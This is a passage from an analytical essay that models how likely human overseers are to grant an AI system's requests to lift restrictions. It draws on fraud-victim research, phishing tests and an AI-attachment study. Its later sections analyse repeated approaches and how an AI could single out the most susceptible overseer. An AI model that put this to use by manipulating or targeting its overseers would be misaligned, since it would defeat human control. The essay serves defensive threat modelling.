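Economists have studied a similar problem in shared projects such as flood defences, where the outcome depends on what many people contribute. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer compared rules for combining these contributions. His short correction to that work, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, so the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides.

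In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's walls. If the defence depends on a single wall's overall strength, the builders' total effort matters. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, the weakest link matters. If there are several walls and only the highest counts, the greatest single effort, or "best shot", matters.

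The average effect of persuasion is a sensible measure for an election, where the outcome depends on the total number of votes. When any one overseer can lift a restriction, the office is closer to a weakest-link system, where security depends on the most susceptible person. But noticing an attack can be a best-shot problem, since one alert colleague may be enough to expose it. An office can therefore be good at detecting attacks even if it is bad at refusing requests.

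In the weakest-link case, Varian found that systems become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group drawn from a varied population is likely to include someone who finds effort more burdensome. If everyone is identical, the number of people makes no difference. Under the basic formula, a breach becomes more likely as the staff grows even if all overseers are equally susceptible, and with random hiring the risk grows at the same rate whether or not people differ. The results differ because Varian's model makes reliability depend only on the lowest effort, whereas the formula treats every overseer as a separate chance of compliance. The weakest-link rule would fit an AI system that could identify the most susceptible overseer and approached nobody else, but it puts too much weight on that person when the system approaches everyone once.

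Adding people can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Ghaffarzadegan illustrates this with aircraft engines in *How a System Backfires*. A plane with more engines is less likely to lose all of them, but more likely to have a fire in at least one, and a single fire can bring it down. The example comes from Scott Sagan, who argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because each extra guard might be working for the attackers. Similarly, an extra code reviewer may catch something that others missed, but if any reviewer can approve code alone, the AI has one more person it can try to persuade.

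Susceptibility may also change as a staff grows. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) notes that hurried hiring can weaken background checks and shorten training. KnowBe4's *Analyzing Training Effectiveness* reports that without good training, 24.6% of staff fall for test messages in the smallest organisations and 40.5% in those with over 10,000 employees. KnowBe4 sells such training, so it has an interest in the result. Part of its explanation is that more people means more mailboxes, which would raise the number of clicks but not the percentage. If the pattern is real, a formula that holds p fixed understates how fast the risk grows with staff size.

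Cutting staff also has drawbacks. Bunn warns that guards who work longer hours may become overtired, and the same might happen to overseers who take on their former colleagues' work. With a larger staff, an organisation can also require two people for any act that one insider could turn into a catastrophe. If it cut its overseers to a handful, it would lower n but might have nobody available to give a second approval.

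## How unevenly fraud victimisation is spread

The uneven staff is an invented example, so only evidence about real people can show whether anyone resembles its most susceptible member. Fraud research is relevant because a fraudster, like an AI system that wants a restriction lifted, needs people to act rather than change their opinions, and can succeed even if almost everyone refuses.

Most surveys report the share of people who fell victim to fraud over some period. That share depends on how often fraudsters target people and how likely people are to comply once targeted, but only the chance of complying is susceptibility. Someone who pays five fraudsters in a year may be very easy to persuade, or may get hundreds of calls. The chance that someone who has complied once will comply again also matters, because it helps show whether the same people are at risk each time.

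### Being targeted and complying

*Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analysed survey answers from 36,202 Chinese households about the previous year. In that year, 58.6% had encountered fraud, for example by phone or text message. Of those households, 6.05% had lost money, which is about 3.5% of all households surveyed.

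Wealth and age were related differently to encountering fraud and to losing money to it. Households that had encountered fraud had about twice the wealth of those that had not, but wealth was not significantly related to which of them lost money. Younger people were more likely to encounter fraud, but among people who encountered it, those who lost money were older on average than those who did not. A survey that recorded only losses would not have shown this reversal in age.

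Even the 6% is a rate for a whole year, not the chance of complying with one approach. If each of these households had faced ten attempts, all with the same independent chance of success, that chance would have been about 0.6%. The survey also missed any fraud that households never recognised.

Other surveys are harder to interpret. *Who Is Next?* (Kadoya, Khan and colleagues, 2021) found that 4.97% of 11,218 people in Japan had been victims of fake bills, loan guarantees or refunds within three years. But it counted people who experienced a fraud and avoided any loss as victims, so the figure lies somewhere between the rate of being targeted and the rate of complying. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of older people reporting fraud in the US Health and Retirement Study rose from 5.0% in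 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. People could have become more susceptible, fraudsters could have made more attempts, or victims could have become more willing to admit it.

An experiment can avoid these problems by approaching everyone in the same way and recording what they do. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented a government agency and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area about supposed suspicious activity on their benefit files. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing, were 86 years old on average and did not know that this was a test. An agent tried to phone each of them twice, and letters gave a number to call.

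Yu and colleagues report that 16.4% of people "converted", meaning they gave personal information or merely talked to the agent without scepticism. The denominator includes the 441 people who never answered or called. Among the 203 who did, 52% converted, about 38% gave some personal information, and about 15% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The agent used none of the high-pressure tactics common in real fraud, so a real scammer might have succeeded more often.

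The experiment shows that compliance with some requests is common, at least in this age group. It doesn't show how unevenly susceptibility was spread, because it gives only one outcome per person. If half of a group complies, everyone may have had a 50% chance of complying, or half may have been certain to comply and the other half certain to refuse. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to observe the same people repeatedly.

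### What fraudsters' own records show

American postal inspectors seized the customer databases of four mail-fraud businesses, two that sold fake psychic services and two that promised lottery or sweepstakes winnings. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) linked the databases, which covered 1999 to 2018, and found about 11.9 million payments from 1.38 million victims. These records don't depend on victims remembering their payments or being willing to admit them.

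About 62% of the victims paid more than once in the period. The average was 8.6 payments, but few victims were close to it. The table compares the actual spread with what chance alone would produce if all these victims had paid at the same constant rate.

| Number of payments | Actual share of victims | Share if all had the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 30% | 7% |
| 5 to 10 | 15% | 68% |
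| 11 to 20 | 8% | 25% |
| More than 20 | 9% | 0.02% |

The 9% of victims who paid more than 20 times averaged 59 payments each. They made about 60% of all payments and supplied 62% of the money, while the 38% who paid once supplied 3%. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) found that the 10,000 most frequent victims had each responded between 82 and 562 times.

Chance therefore cannot explain the differences between victims, but there are other explanations besides unequal susceptibility. Some victims were on the databases for many years and others only briefly. More importantly, as the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) points out, the databases list payments but not the letters that got no reply. Fraudsters write more often to people who have paid and trade those people's names with other fraudsters,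 which can turn a modest difference in susceptibility into a large difference in payments. Suppose one person gets 12 letters a year and pays in response to 10% of them, while another gets 60 and pays in response to 20%. The second person is twice as susceptible but makes ten times as many payments.

The records also suggest that a person can be susceptible to one kind of request and not to another. About 81% of the victims appeared in only one of the four databases, and only 10% had paid both a psychic and a lottery or sweepstakes scheme. This may partly reflect which businesses had the victims' addresses. But Kadoya and colleagues also found that different frauds in Japan had different kinds of victims. Men were more often victims of fake bills, for example, while victims of refund fraud tended to be older, with more assets and less income. An organisation that identified the overseer most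 likely to hand over a password might therefore learn little about who would approve unsafe code.

A survey of known victims found a similarly wide spread across several kinds of fraud. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, sent questionnaires to addresses from which postal inspectors had intercepted payments to fraudsters. The 823 respondents in the analysis, all aged 60 or over, reported an average of 7.6 incidents in the past year, with a standard deviation of 11.2 and a range from 0 to 50. DeLiema and colleagues counted "10 or more times" as ten for each of five types of fraud, which capped the total at 50, so the true maximum could be much higher.

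If each person's incidents happened at random around their own yearly rate, these figures would imply that the standard deviation of the rates was about 1.4 times their average. In the invented example of the uneven staff, the standard deviation of susceptibility is about 4.9 times the average, which is considerably more unequal. But almost all the households in this group had already paid a fraudster, and a sample that included the large majority who never pay would be more unequal than this one.

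About a third of the respondents reported no incidents, although someone at their address had sent a payment. Shame, forgetting or failing to recognise the fraud could explain some of these answers. But inspectors had started collecting the addresses in July 2021, two years before the survey, so some payments were too old to count as past-year incidents. The letters were also addressed to the household, so the person who filled in the questionnaire may not have been the one who paid.

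### Flag and boost

Victimology, the study of crime victims, has two main explanations for why past victims are more likely to become victims again. Farrell, Tseloni and colleagues call them "flag" and "boost" in *Victim Careers and "Career Victims"?*. "Flag" is the explanation that some people were at higher risk from the start, and an incident merely reveals it. "Boost" is the explanation that the incident itself raises the risk of another, at least for a while.

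The same counts can fit either account exactly. Imagine two populations of 1,000 people, in which a fraudster approaches everyone twice.

| | Flag population | Boost population |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of complying at the start | 50% for 100 people, 0% for the other 900 | 3.8% for everyone |
| Chance after complying once | Unchanged | 65% |
| People who never comply | 925 | 925 |
| People who comply once | 50 | 50 |
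| People who comply twice | 25 | 25 |

A researcher who knew only how many times each person had complied could not tell the populations apart. Knowing the order of events would help, because about 50 people comply with the first approach in the flag population and 38 in the boost population. But even the order would not be conclusive. The results would match the flag population in both order and number if everyone began with a 5% chance of complying, which rose to 50% after complying and fell to 2.6% after refusing.

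If a staff of overseers were like the flag population, a tenth of them would be highly susceptible before anyone approached them, and removing their access would remove the whole risk. In the boost population, nobody is more susceptible than anyone else until they have complied once. Because the boost follows the first act of compliance, it affects the risk of a first breach only if that act is too minor to cause a breach but makes a more serious act more likely. High counts among repeat victims are therefore evidence of an especially susceptible overseer only to the extent that flag explains them.

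Research on other crimes supports both accounts. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, followed people through three rounds of interviews in the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers crimes such as assault and robbery. Lasting differences between people and households explained part of the repetition. Past victimisation still predicted later victimisation after Tseloni and Pease allowed for those differences, which they took as evidence of some boost. That conclusion depends on how well their model captured differences the survey did not measure.

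Evidence on fraud is thinner. Snyder and Golladay's *It Happened Again* compared single and repeat victims of financial fraud in another US survey and found some support for boost and less for flag. But everyone compared was already a victim, so the study would understate lasting differences between people if those differences mainly determine who becomes a victim in the first place.

Langton and colleagues found that, in the fraudsters' databases, the average gap between a victim's first and second payments was 201 days, but after 20 payments it was 20 days. This is consistent with a boost, but the average would shrink in this way even if no individual ever sped up, because the early average includes people who paid twice and stopped, while the later one covers only the most frequent victims. The businesses may also have written more often to people who kept paying.

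Langton and colleagues also looked for persistence, using 2,857 addresses from which postal inspectors knew people had recently sent money to fraudsters. About 70% of the addresses were already in the seized databases, which ended in 2018 and listed only 1.38 million victims in a country of more than 300 million people. Many households had therefore been paying fraudsters for years. This fits the flag account well, but households can also stay on fraudsters' lists for years, which could produce the same pattern.

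They then divided the addresses at random into groups, two of which received warnings by post. In the group that received none, inspectors intercepted another payment within four months from 8.9% of addresses with one known payment, 29.2% of those with several recent payments, and 31.6% of those that were also in the old databases. The observed risk was therefore roughly three times as high for addresses with a record of repeated payment. The 8.9% is only eight of 90 addresses, and is consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 17%. Even among the long-term victims, more than two-thirds sent no payment that inspectors caught during those months.

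The warnings had a modest effect. Across all addresses, 28.6% of those that received no warning paid again, compared with 23.5% of those that received a series of mailings. Evidently, not everyone who learns that they have been defrauded becomes wary, although mailings were still arriving during part of the four months.

The boost may also affect the fraudster more than the victim. A fraudster who receives a payment learns that the address is worth writing to, which raises the victim's exposure without changing their susceptibility. Becoming a victim could also raise susceptibility. The review *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* describes shame, social withdrawal and loss of confidence after fraud, with more persistent distress among repeat victims. It is less clear whether these effects make people more likely to comply again, and some victims presumably learn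 to be careful. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who said they had been defrauded before were no more likely than others to convert, but only 19 of them answered or called, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

### What predicts victimisation

If susceptibility were spread very unevenly and followed visible characteristics, researchers should be able to predict who will comply. Xu and colleagues tried this with 150 features of each household, including income, spending, education and attitude to risk. They trained one machine-learning model to predict which households would encounter fraud and another to predict which of those would lose money.

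Xu and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model of exposure scored 0.675, so it predicted moderately well whom fraudsters would reach. The model of losses scored 0.577, which is barely better than guessing who would comply. The survey included few psychological questions, and Xu and colleagues suggest that more of them might have improved the predictions.

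DeLiema and colleagues did ask such questions, and found that each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale went with 46% more incidents. People who could not easily find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more, and people who played the lottery or entered sweepstakes also tended to report more. Together, the characteristics in the study explained only 23% of the variation in incidents, measured on a logarithmic scale. Because DeLiema and colleagues asked about everything at the same time, the loneliness and money trouble may have followed the fraud.

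Leguizamon and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring people's sense of financial vulnerability in 2018 and asking about fraud in 2022. Higher scores were associated with 1.62 times the odds of becoming a victim. For someone with a 10% risk, the risk would rise to about 15%. That increase is useful to know about a population, but it is little help in predicting whether any one person will be defrauded.

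Loneliness shows why exposure should be separated from susceptibility. It predicted the number of incidents in the American survey of known victims, and Kadoya and colleagues found it among victims of all three kinds of fraud in Japan. Yet in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, where everyone received the same approach, people who converted were no lonelier than sceptical people. Lonely people may answer more calls and enter more sweepstakes, and so meet more fraudsters, without being more likely to comply with any one of them. Or they may not be susceptible to the kind of request the experiment made, which offered neither company nor money. The clearest difference Yu and colleagues found was that people who converted were the least aware of scams.

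Age is also a weak predictor of repeat victimisation. The National Institute of Justice reports that, in the fraudsters' databases, victims in their 70s and 80s were only 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s. DeLiema and colleagues found no significant relationship between age and the number of fraud incidents among people over 60.

The payment records show large differences between victims that the predictors largely fail to explain, so these weak predictions don't imply that people are about equally susceptible. Some of the differences may come from exposure, some from unmeasured traits, and some from circumstances that had changed by the time a researcher asked about them.

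### Temporary vulnerability

Susceptibility can change with events in a person's life. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* (Bar Lev, Maha and Topliceanu, 2022) describes interviews with 31 victims of investment fraud. Shortly before the fraudster contacted them, some had gained money and were wondering where to invest it, while others had lost money and needed to replace it quickly. Others had become their family's only earner, had stopped work to care for a parent or faced a large expense such as a wedding. The review also distinguishes lifelong isolation from isolation that follows a bad event.

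These interviews had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much such events raise the risk. Many people lose money or pay for weddings without falling for a fraud. Bereavement and illness could plausibly have similar effects, by cutting people off from those they would normally consult or leaving them too tired to check a request. But the large studies are poorly suited to testing this. DeLiema and colleagues found that married people reported no fewer incidents than unmarried people, but their comparison did not distinguish someone widowed last month from someone widowed ten years ago.

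Payments varied much less by month than from person to person. In the fraudsters' databases, they were about 17% above average in March and 11% below it in November. Langton and colleagues suggest that victims may have been saving for the end-of-year holidays. The number of letters may also have varied with the season.

Temporary vulnerability would change what an organisation could learn from testing its staff. Suppose each of 100 overseers has a 1% chance in any month of being in a state in which they would comply half the time, and in other months would comply about 0.505% of the time. In a typical month, this staff would look much like the uneven staff, with one person far more susceptible than the rest. But that person would change from month to month, and over a year about 11 different people would spend at least one month in that state.

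If the organisation identified January's most susceptible overseer and permanently removed that person's access, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of the other 99 would comply with a single approach in February. In the uneven staff, where susceptibility is fixed, the same step cuts the chance from 70% to 39%. Real hardships usually last longer than a month, so a test would stay useful for longer. Some, such as a round of redundancies, could also affect many overseers at once.

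Each pattern is probably only part of the explanation. Some of the 38% who paid fraudsters only once may have been going through a bad month, but that can't explain the people who paid dozens of times over several years. An organisation would need to test the same people at different times to learn which pattern better describes its own staff.

### From fraud victims to overseers

The fraud figures are not a direct measure of overseers' susceptibility. Respondents in the survey of known victims were 78 years old on average, and most of those who gave their income had less than $50,000 a year. Mail-fraud victims typically sent about $20 to $40 from home to a stranger who promised luck or money. An overseer who opens a network connection for an AI system breaks a workplace rule, may lose their job and often has colleagues who might notice. Victims of investment fraud often know more about finance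 than the general public, so education alone does not guarantee safety. But employers choose and train their overseers and can select for caution, which does not happen with the recipients of fraudulent letters.

The degree of inequality may not carry over to AI persuasion either. Under-reporting in surveys makes fraud look rarer than it is, and could hide some of the most frequent victims. Unequal exposure, by contrast, makes susceptibility look more unevenly spread than it is, because fraudsters concentrate on people who have already paid. An AI system that approached every overseer once would expose them all equally, so their compliance would probably be less concentrated than the fraudsters' databases suggest. Workplace phishing tests are closer to this, since employers can send similar messages to the same people several times.

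Some evidence is less reassuring about workplaces. DeLiema and colleagues found no fewer incidents among respondents who lived with others, saw friends and family more often or asked people they trusted for financial advice, although criminologists often expect people to be safer from crime when someone nearby could intervene. Victims may not mention an offer to anyone, sometimes because the fraudster has told them to keep it secret. Similarly, alert colleagues give an overseer little protection if the request arrives privately and the overseer doesn't mention it.

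## What repeated attempts add

An AI system that is refused can ask again, perhaps in a different form or under another name. The usual calculation treats the attempts as independent. If a person complies with probability p each time, the chance that they comply at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, the chance over ten attempts is 9.6%.

That is correct for a person whose susceptibility really is 1% every time. It fails when 1% is an average over people who differ, because a refusal is evidence about the person who refused. If the system picks one member of the uneven staff at random, the chance that they comply with the first approach is 1%. If they refuse, they are less likely to be the person with 50% susceptibility, so the chance for the next approach falls to 0.76%. It falls to 0.63% after another refusal and eventually settles near 0.505%. Over ten approaches, the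 chance that they comply at least once is 5.9%, compared with 9.6% for a member of the even staff.

The gap matters more for a group. If an organisation hires ten overseers at random and the system approaches each of them ten times, the chance that at least one complies is 63% when the population they are drawn from is like the even staff, and 45% when it is like the uneven staff. An analyst who knew only the average, and treated an uneven population as even, would overstate the risk.

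For a fixed staff, differences between people still raise the chance of a breach. If the system approaches all 100 members of each staff twice, the chance is 91% for the uneven staff and 87% for the even one. But a randomly hired staff may not include the highly susceptible person, and asking the others again does little to make up for that person's absence.

Repeated attempts also weaken the defence of restricting access, described above. Cutting the number of overseers who can open a connection from 60 to 10 lowered the chance of a breach from 45% to 10%, but only if the system approached each of them once. If it made all 60 approaches to the remaining ten people, the chance would return to 45% if they were all alike, or rise to 33% if they were drawn from the uneven mix. An organisation that restricts access therefore also needs to limit the number of requests the system can make.

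### The beta-binomial model

Real populations contain more than two types of people. The beta-binomial, the standard model for repeated yes-or-no responses from people who differ, lets susceptibility take any value between 0 and 1. Each person's susceptibility is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b and stays fixed. It is the probability that the person says yes to any one approach, independently of the others. The average susceptibility is a/(a + b). For a given average, people are more alike when a + b is larger.

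The chance that a randomly chosen person refuses all k approaches is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance of one more refusal from someone who has refused every time so far. More generally, if a person has complied s times and refused r times, the chance that they comply with the next attempt is (a + s)/(a + b + s + r). Each refusal lowers that chance a little, and when the average is small, one compliance raises it a lot.

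The model assumes that an overseer's susceptibility does not change with experience and that every attempt is equally strong. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the model gives a baseline to compare real records against.

### What phishing tests show

The best long-run records of how employees respond to repeated attempts come from phishing tests. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. They clicked on 5.7% of the emails.

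Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Across the ten messages used, the share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%, with an average of about 13%.

The table compares the results with what would happen if everyone in each study were equally susceptible.

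| | Observed | If all were equally susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues: clicked at least once | 32% | 37% |
| Clicked at least twice | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Ho and colleagues: clicked at least once | 56% | about 65% |
| Clicked at least twice | 26% | about 24% |
| Clicked at least three times | 9.8% | about 5% |
| Clicked at least four times | 3.5% | under 1% |

In both studies, fewer people clicked at all and more clicked repeatedly than would be expected if everyone were equally susceptible. The differences in susceptibility are real but moderate. A beta-binomial model with a = 0.9 and b = 15 reproduces both figures from Lain and colleagues almost exactly, and in that model the standard deviation of susceptibility is about equal to its average. The ratio of standard deviation to average was about 1.4 for the yearly fraud rates of known victims and is 4.9 for the uneven staff.

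Warnings, rather than differences between people, explain some of even this moderate spread. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of the employees to see a warning above the simulated emails. Those employees clicked on about 3.5% of messages, and the rest clicked on 10.1%. If people had been identical apart from the warnings, 8.3% of them would have clicked at least twice. Chance alone would produce 7.2%, so the warnings explain about two-fifths of the excess of repeat clickers over chance.

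Reports of repeat clicking often leave out this comparison with chance. "Phishing for Long Tails", a 2021 paper, found that a minority of users made most of the clicks. That alone is weak evidence of unequal susceptibility, because whenever fewer than half of a staff click at all, a minority makes all the clicks, even if everyone is equally susceptible. The data from Lain and colleagues allow a fairer test. The 9.8% of employees who clicked more than once made 51% of the clicks. If all employees had been equally susceptible, 7.2% would have clicked more than once, and they would have made about a third of the clicks.

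We can use the same data to test whether a workforce contains people like the most susceptible member of the uneven staff. Lain and colleagues also recorded dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake site or enabling the hidden commands in an attachment. If 1% of the employees (147 people) had a 50% chance of taking such an action in response to each of the eight messages, about 21 of them would have done so at least six times. Lain and colleagues mention one person who fell for six, as the extreme case. The uneven staff is therefore a poor description of how these employees responded to phishing.

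The records are less informative about what happens after many more attempts. The beta-binomial model fitted to the eight emails implies that 84% of employees would click at least once in 100. A cruder model, in which 56% of employees click on one message in ten and the rest never click, also gives 32% for at least one click in eight emails, and its 10.5% for at least two is close to the actual figure. But under this model, no more than 56% would ever click, however many emails they received. The models differ on whether some people are immune, and eight attempts are too few to settle that.

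Ho and colleagues give some reason to doubt that many people are immune to clicking on test emails. The share of employees in their study who had clicked at least once rose steadily, from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven test emails clicked on the last one. Someone who has passed a few tests may not yet have received the message that would work on them, particularly when the strongest messages are much more effective than the weakest.

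### Whether people change with experience

People may learn from earlier approaches, in which case the beta-binomial model overstates the effect of later ones. They may also tire of refusing, or come to trust whoever keeps asking. Even modest changes in susceptibility would matter. If a person had a 1% chance of being persuaded by the first approach and each refusal cut that chance by a tenth, the probability that at least one of ten approaches would succeed would be 6.3%, compared with 9.6% if the chance stayed constant. If each refusal raised the chance by a tenth, the probability would be 15%.

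The 6.3% is close to the 5.9% for a random member of the uneven staff, whose susceptibility never changes. An organisation whose test results improved could not tell from the overall rate whether its people were learning or the remaining refusers had always been hard to persuade.

Randomised tests have found little benefit from training, which should be the most favourable case for learning because the employer explains each mistake. Lain and colleagues sent half of their participants to a training page whenever they fell for a simulation. That half later clicked more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087. At the medical centre Ho and colleagues studied, employees who received training failed at a rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than employees who saw an error page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

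Teaching people in advance did no better at an American financial technology company. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) assigned 12,511 employees to lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, or no training, and then sent each of them one simulated phishing email. Training did not significantly affect whether employees clicked, but the difficulty of the email did. Click rates were 7% for emails that were easy to recognize as phishing and 15% for hard ones.

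The main contrary result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing message had to complete a short course before returning to work. The rate of unsafe actions halved within six months. About 35% of employees fell for at least one message, and some 70% of those did not do so again. Compulsory training may well work better than pages that people can close. But the study had no untrained group, and its messages ranged from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of recipients. Less convincing messages in the later months could therefore have produced the same improvement. It is also unsurprising that most people who fell once did not fall again, since the same was true of the employees Lain and colleagues studied, half of whom had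 no training.

For phishing, then, a fixed susceptibility is a tolerable approximation. It may be a worse one for direct requests from an AI system, because a person who doesn't click a phishing link often hasn't refused anything. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), employees at a university opened only 35% of the test emails for which the university tracked opening, and they learned nothing from the ones they didn't open. An overseer who considers a strange request and turns it down has learned something about the system that made it, and may also report it.

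Hydari and colleagues had the longest record, covering 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 employees between June 2016 and February 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of messages. Those who clicked in one test had a 20.0% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9.3% for those who did not. If that gap came entirely from lasting differences between people, the standard deviation of susceptibility would be about 0.9 times its average, close to the figure for Lain and colleagues.

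However, clicking might also make a person more likely to click again, which is the "boost" explanation from victimology. Hydari and colleagues used several statistical models to separate this effect from lasting differences between people, the "flag" explanation. A simple model put the effect of a previous click at 11.6 percentage points. After they allowed for lasting differences and for each employee's changing history, their estimates ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are, but this relies on the lowest estimate, under which lasting differences account for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect. Their preferred estimate is 7.1 points. If that is right, clicking itself accounts for about three-fifths of the original 11.6 points, so the data are consistent with a substantial boost.

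One possible cause is that employees who clicked saw a friendly educational page and suffered no penalty, which may have taught them that clicking was safe. People who spent longer on the page were slightly more likely to click next time than people who dismissed it, which fits this explanation. But people chose whether to read the page, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A previous click also had a larger effect when the two messages were more alike. The effect was 4.1 points when the next message used none of the same kinds of appeal, and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. An overseer who grants a small improper request may therefore be more likely to grant a similar one later, but not much more likely to grant other kinds. An organisation can use the small lapse as a warning of where a larger one might occur.

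None of these studies can show what happens when requests come quickly. The test emails usually arrived about a month or more apart, while an overseer who approves an AI agent's actions might see dozens of requests in a day. Hydari and colleagues cite research showing that people are much worse at detecting phishing when they are doing several tasks at once. An overseer's chance of complying could rise as they tire during a long shift and fall again by morning, so the number of requests per hour may matter as much as the total.

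### Weeks of conversation with the same system

Unlike the recipient of a phishing email, who hears from a stranger, an overseer may talk with the same AI system every working day. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes influence as something that can build up over repeated exposure. That part of the talk draws on an AISI experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The experiment is the closest available test of whether people form a bond with an AI system that the system could use to influence them.

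Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, rather than prompting it, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional concerns or UK policy.

The friendlier versions became less appealing over the month, but participants grew more attached to them. In the first session, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a scale from 0 to 100, and by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Participants felt sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Attachment was highest with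 the moderately friendly version rather than the friendliest.

Reliance is the measure most relevant to compliance. It covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it gave. The friendlier versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The topic mattered more, with people who discussed emotional concerns scoring 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy. That gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. An overseer's conversations are mostly about work, so the 2.7-point effect may be the better guide unless the conversations become personal.

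Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less, a combination they call signals of dependency. That is below the 28% expected by chance if the two trends were unrelated, since sadness rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. The randomised comparison is better evidence that the AI's behaviour matters, because about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked with a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

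The experiment shows that an AI system's effect on people can change over a month, which a one-session test would miss. Four weeks of conversations with the friendlier versions affected people's wish for AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The study does not measure susceptibility, however, because the models never asked participants to do anything forbidden or against their interests. A person can miss a chatbot and still refuse to give it a password. Four weeks is also short compared with the length of a job, and overseers who see a system make mistakes may grow warier of it.

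### From clicks to breaches

A click takes a second, and the person usually doesn't know they are deciding anything important. The medical centre had also assured its staff that test results would not affect their employment. An overseer who knowingly lifts a restriction has time to think and far more to lose, so there is no reliable way to estimate how often overseers would lift restrictions from how often people click.

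Rates can differ a lot even between steps of a phishing attack. At the university, employees clicked on 12.5% of messages but submitted a password for only 3.0% of the messages that requested one. At the company studied by Lain and colleagues, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action.

Phishing more closely resembles breaches that overseers cause without realising it, such as approving a harmless-looking change that opens a network connection. In both cases, the target is busy and the request looks routine. The tests may understate the danger in one respect, because the emails used by Lain and colleagues imitated broad campaigns aimed at the whole company. An AI system could tailor its messages to individuals and reply to their questions, which nobody did in the tests.

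People may also differ more in their susceptibility to serious requests than in their susceptibility to clicking. Suppose, as in the earlier bell-curve example, that people comply when their readiness passes a threshold, and that readiness depends partly on a lasting trait and partly on luck that day. To match the clicks recorded by Lain and colleagues, the trait must account for about a fifth of the variation in readiness. If the threshold then rises until only 1% of approaches succeed, the standard deviation of susceptibility grows from about 1.0 to about 1.5 times the average, and if only 0.1% succeed, to about 2.4 times. The underlying differences between people stay the same, but when the request is more demanding, the few who are most ready account for a larger share of the compliance. The bell curve is an assumption, and the traits behind a careless click may have little to do with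 those behind a deliberate breach.

The next table shows how such a spread would affect the results of repeated approaches to one randomly chosen person when the average susceptibility is 1%. The middle column uses a beta-binomial model with a standard deviation 1.5 times the average.

| Approaches | Everyone equal | Spread extrapolated from phishing | Uneven staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
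| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 28% | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 40% |

With the extrapolated spread, the usual formula gives a result that is only slightly too high for ten approaches, so an organisation could use it as a cautious estimate. For a hundred approaches, the result is too high by more than half. Both comparisons assume that people stay as susceptible as they were at the start and that the system chooses whom to approach at random.

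## How the most susceptible person can be singled out

An AI system with information about its overseers can use it to choose whom to approach. This can raise the chance that one approach succeeds from 1% to 50% in the uneven staff, but it doesn't help in the even staff, where everyone is an equally good target. The table shows the chance that at least one person complies if the system approaches each of its chosen targets once.

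| Targets | Even staff | Uneven staff |
|---|---|---|
| One person at random | 1% | 1% |
| The most susceptible person | 1% | 50% |
| Ten people at random | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| A shortlist of ten with an 80% chance of including the most susceptible person | 9.6% | 43% |
| All 100 people | 63% | 70% |

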